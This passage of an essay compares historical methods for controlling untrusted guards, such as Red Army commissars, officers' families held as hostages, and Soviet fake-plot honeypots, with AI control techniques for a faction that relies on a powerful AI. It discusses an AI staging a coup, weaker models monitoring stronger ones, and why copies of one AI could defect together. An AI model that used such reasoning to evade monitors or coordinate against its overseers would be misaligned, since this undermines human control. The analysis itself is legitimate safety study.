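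This arrangement has the drawbacks De Bruin describes. The AI would detect the forty recruiting and training the guards, and might act before the guards were ready. An armed counterweight also makes a coup more likely to turn into a civil war. In the Dominican Republic, a coup in 1963 was bloodless, but one in 1965 escalated into war. A long fight between drones and the people sent to switch them off could destroy much of the capital, even if the people won.

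### Would a less capable guard be safer?

Rulers have also protected themselves by choosing less competent guards. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011) as the first formal model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence. In the model, a competent vizier, or chief adviser, is better at judging how strong an enemy is, and so at knowing when he would gain by betraying the ruler. The ruler therefore chooses someone less able, but not a complete fool, who would waste resources on enemies that pose no danger.

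The forty could do the same by running the country on an older AI. Suppose their newest model has a 90% chance of holding off a strong foreign rival and a 20% chance of overthrowing them, and the older one's chances are 70% and 5%. They survive 72% of the time with the newest model and about 67% with the older one, so they should use the newest. Against a weak rival, which the newest model would hold off 98% of the time and the older one 95%, the forty survive 78% of the time with the newest and 90% with the older one. The less capable AI is the better choice once the outside danger is small, which is also when a guard has the most reason to rebel in McMahon and Slantchev's model.

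McMahon and Slantchev argue against appointing mediocre generals. They say that a general's talent costs the ruler nothing, while troops and equipment are expensive, so the ruler should appoint the ablest general available and provide fewer resources. For the forty, this would mean a brilliant AI with very restricted permissions.

The advice saves money, but it doesn't make the guard less dangerous. In their model, an army's strength is its resources multiplied by its commander's competence. If the AI were ten times as competent as a human general, the forty would have to give it a tenth as many drones to be as safe from it as from the general, and it would then fight the enemy no better than the general would. A very capable AI might also find ways to get more drones, which generals in the model can't do.

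Gehlbach describes newer work with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which the danger is that the deputy may try to replace the ruler. In that model, the ruler's ability matters most. Kemal Atatürk was capable enough to rely on the equally talented İsmet İnönü for most of his rule. Stalin chose Molotov, who was able but not brilliant. Idi Amin had no regular right-hand man, perhaps because, as in the model, a ruler who would probably lose a contest for power must give up more to keep a deputy content than the deputy is worth.

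Compared with their AI, the forty are all in Idi Amin's position. If the model also applies to AI, they shouldn't have a deputy like this, but unlike Amin, they can't run the country without one.

### Tsarist officers in the Red Army

The Bolsheviks won a civil war with the help of a large body of skilled officers they had strong reason to distrust. They seized power in Russia in late 1917 and soon faced the war with very few trained officers of their own. Leon Trotsky, who took charge of the war ministry in March 1918, decided to use former tsarist officers. Many of them despised the revolution, and their former comrades were leading the White armies against it.

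About 8,000 former tsarist officers volunteered for the Red Army in its first months, and it conscripted roughly 48,000 more between the summer of 1918 and August 1920. At the end of 1918, former tsarist officers made up about three quarters of its commanders and staff. Of the 20 people who commanded a front during the civil war, 17 were former tsarist officers, as were both of the army's commanders-in-chief.

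The Bolsheviks watched their army commanders through commissars, political officers whom the party trusted. A commander's order was valid only with the commissar's signature, which meant that the commissar saw no treason in it. Few commissars could have judged whether an attack was a good idea, and they weren't supposed to. Trotsky gave them a narrower question that they had some hope of answering, an arrangement close to having a weaker trusted model check a stronger AI's instructions.

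He also held the commissars responsible for failure. In August 1918 he announced that if a unit retreated without orders, its commissar would be shot first and its commander second. Later that month, after a regiment fled from the fighting near Kazan, a firing squad shot its commissar and commander along with some of the soldiers.

The officers' families were hostages. On 30 September 1918, Trotsky ordered the army to record where officers' relatives lived and to arrest the families of those who went over to the enemy. The order was hard to carry out. In December he complained that officers had defected and nobody knew where their families were. The officers also had ordinary reasons to serve, such as pay and rations in a hungry country, and some thought it their duty to defend Russia whoever governed it.

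Some officers betrayed the Bolsheviks anyway. In July 1918 Mikhail Muravyov, a former tsarist lieutenant colonel who commanded the whole Eastern Front, sailed down the Volga to Simbirsk with troops and called on his armies to change sides. Local Bolsheviks invited him to a meeting and shot him there, and the revolt collapsed. A few weeks later, when the Whites and their allies took Kazan, much of the General Staff Academy defected to them. In June 1919 the commander of the Ninth Army defected during a White offensive.

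The security police also raised false alarms. In July 1919 they arrested Jukums Vācietis, who had just been replaced as commander-in-chief, on suspicion of conspiracy. They held him for several months and then let him go back to work.

Lenin admitted in the same month that hundreds of the military experts were traitors, but insisted that tens of thousands had served steadily and that the Red Army couldn't have existed without them. The army's later success supported his view. It grew to around five million people and had beaten the main White forces by the end of 1920.

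So a ruling faction can get excellent work out of guards it doesn't trust, even when some are actively disloyal. But the Bolsheviks had advantages that the forty lack. The party had more than 300,000 members by March 1919, over six for every officer the army conscripted, and could survive losing many of them. Muravyov could do nothing without soldiers willing to follow him, and his soldiers were no longer willing once he was dead. The Whites also put captured officers on trial for having served the Reds, so an officer who had fought for the Bolsheviks for a year couldn't count on a welcome if he changed sides.

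Soviet police also had a version of the honeypot. In the 1920s they ran a fake monarchist underground known as the Trust, partly staffed by real former tsarist officials, and waited to see who would join. In 1925 they used it to lure the British agent Sidney Reilly across the border, then arrested him and later shot him. The trap worked because conspirators need allies and can't easily tell which ones are genuine. If one officer in ten is an informer, a plotter who has to approach ten others has a 65% chance of approaching at least one informer. An AI that can carry out its plan with copies of itself doesn't have to approach anyone else.

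### Where the comparison fails

The methods rulers used to control their guards match AI control techniques fairly well in theory. The last column of the table shows what the rulers' methods relied on.

| Old method | Closest AI control method | Why it worked on people |
|---|---|---|
| Commissars | Monitoring by a trusted model | Treason often looked different from normal orders, and the officer couldn't rewrite what the commissar saw |
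| Counterbalancing | Divided permissions | Rival forces wanted different things |
| Informers and fake plots | Honeypots | Plotters needed strangers' help |
| Hostages | Threat of retraining or shutdown | The ruler knew whom the officer loved |

An AI is in some respects much easier to manage than an officer. The forty can test copies of it before giving it power, and they can try to train away its ambition while keeping its skill. Trotsky could do neither with Muravyov before giving him an army. If the forty can do both reliably, they are in a better position than the record of human guards suggests, but the audit results described earlier give them little reason to count on that.

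Hostages are the hardest of the old methods to replace, because an AI has no family and may not care if one copy is deleted while others survive. It presumably values something, and the ruling faction might threaten that instead. But the faction would need to know what the AI values, and a disloyal AI would be hiding that.

The biggest difference may be that AI guards can be copies of one another. Suppose each of the Red Army's 48,000 conscripted officers had an independent 2% chance of turning traitor. About 960 would do so, and the army could carry on, as the real one did. If the officers were all copies of one officer with a 2% chance of being a traitor, the average number of traitors would still be 960, but there would be a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance that all 48,000 would change sides at once. Commissars are a good defence against officers defecting a few at a time, but a poor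 one against the whole officer corps defecting together.

A sceptic could reply that arguments of this sort prove too much. An unfinished forum post, *Without Fundamental Advances, Rebellion and Coup d’État are the Inevitable Outcomes*, makes this point, apparently as a joke. It takes the outline of an argument that powerful AI will escape human control, applies it to dictators of large countries and their subordinates, and concludes that there should be few or no dictatorships in any period of history. In fact there have been many, and many dictators died of natural causes even though their subordinates were collectively far stronger than they were, had goals of their own and kept meeting new situations.

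The joke is a fair warning against claiming that a weaker party can never control a stronger one, but it depends on the word "collectively". Stalin's generals could easily have removed him if they had all agreed to on the same day, but he was protected because no general could safely ask the others whether they would join. Few guards in history could have found out whether they all agreed as easily as the copies that make up an AI could.
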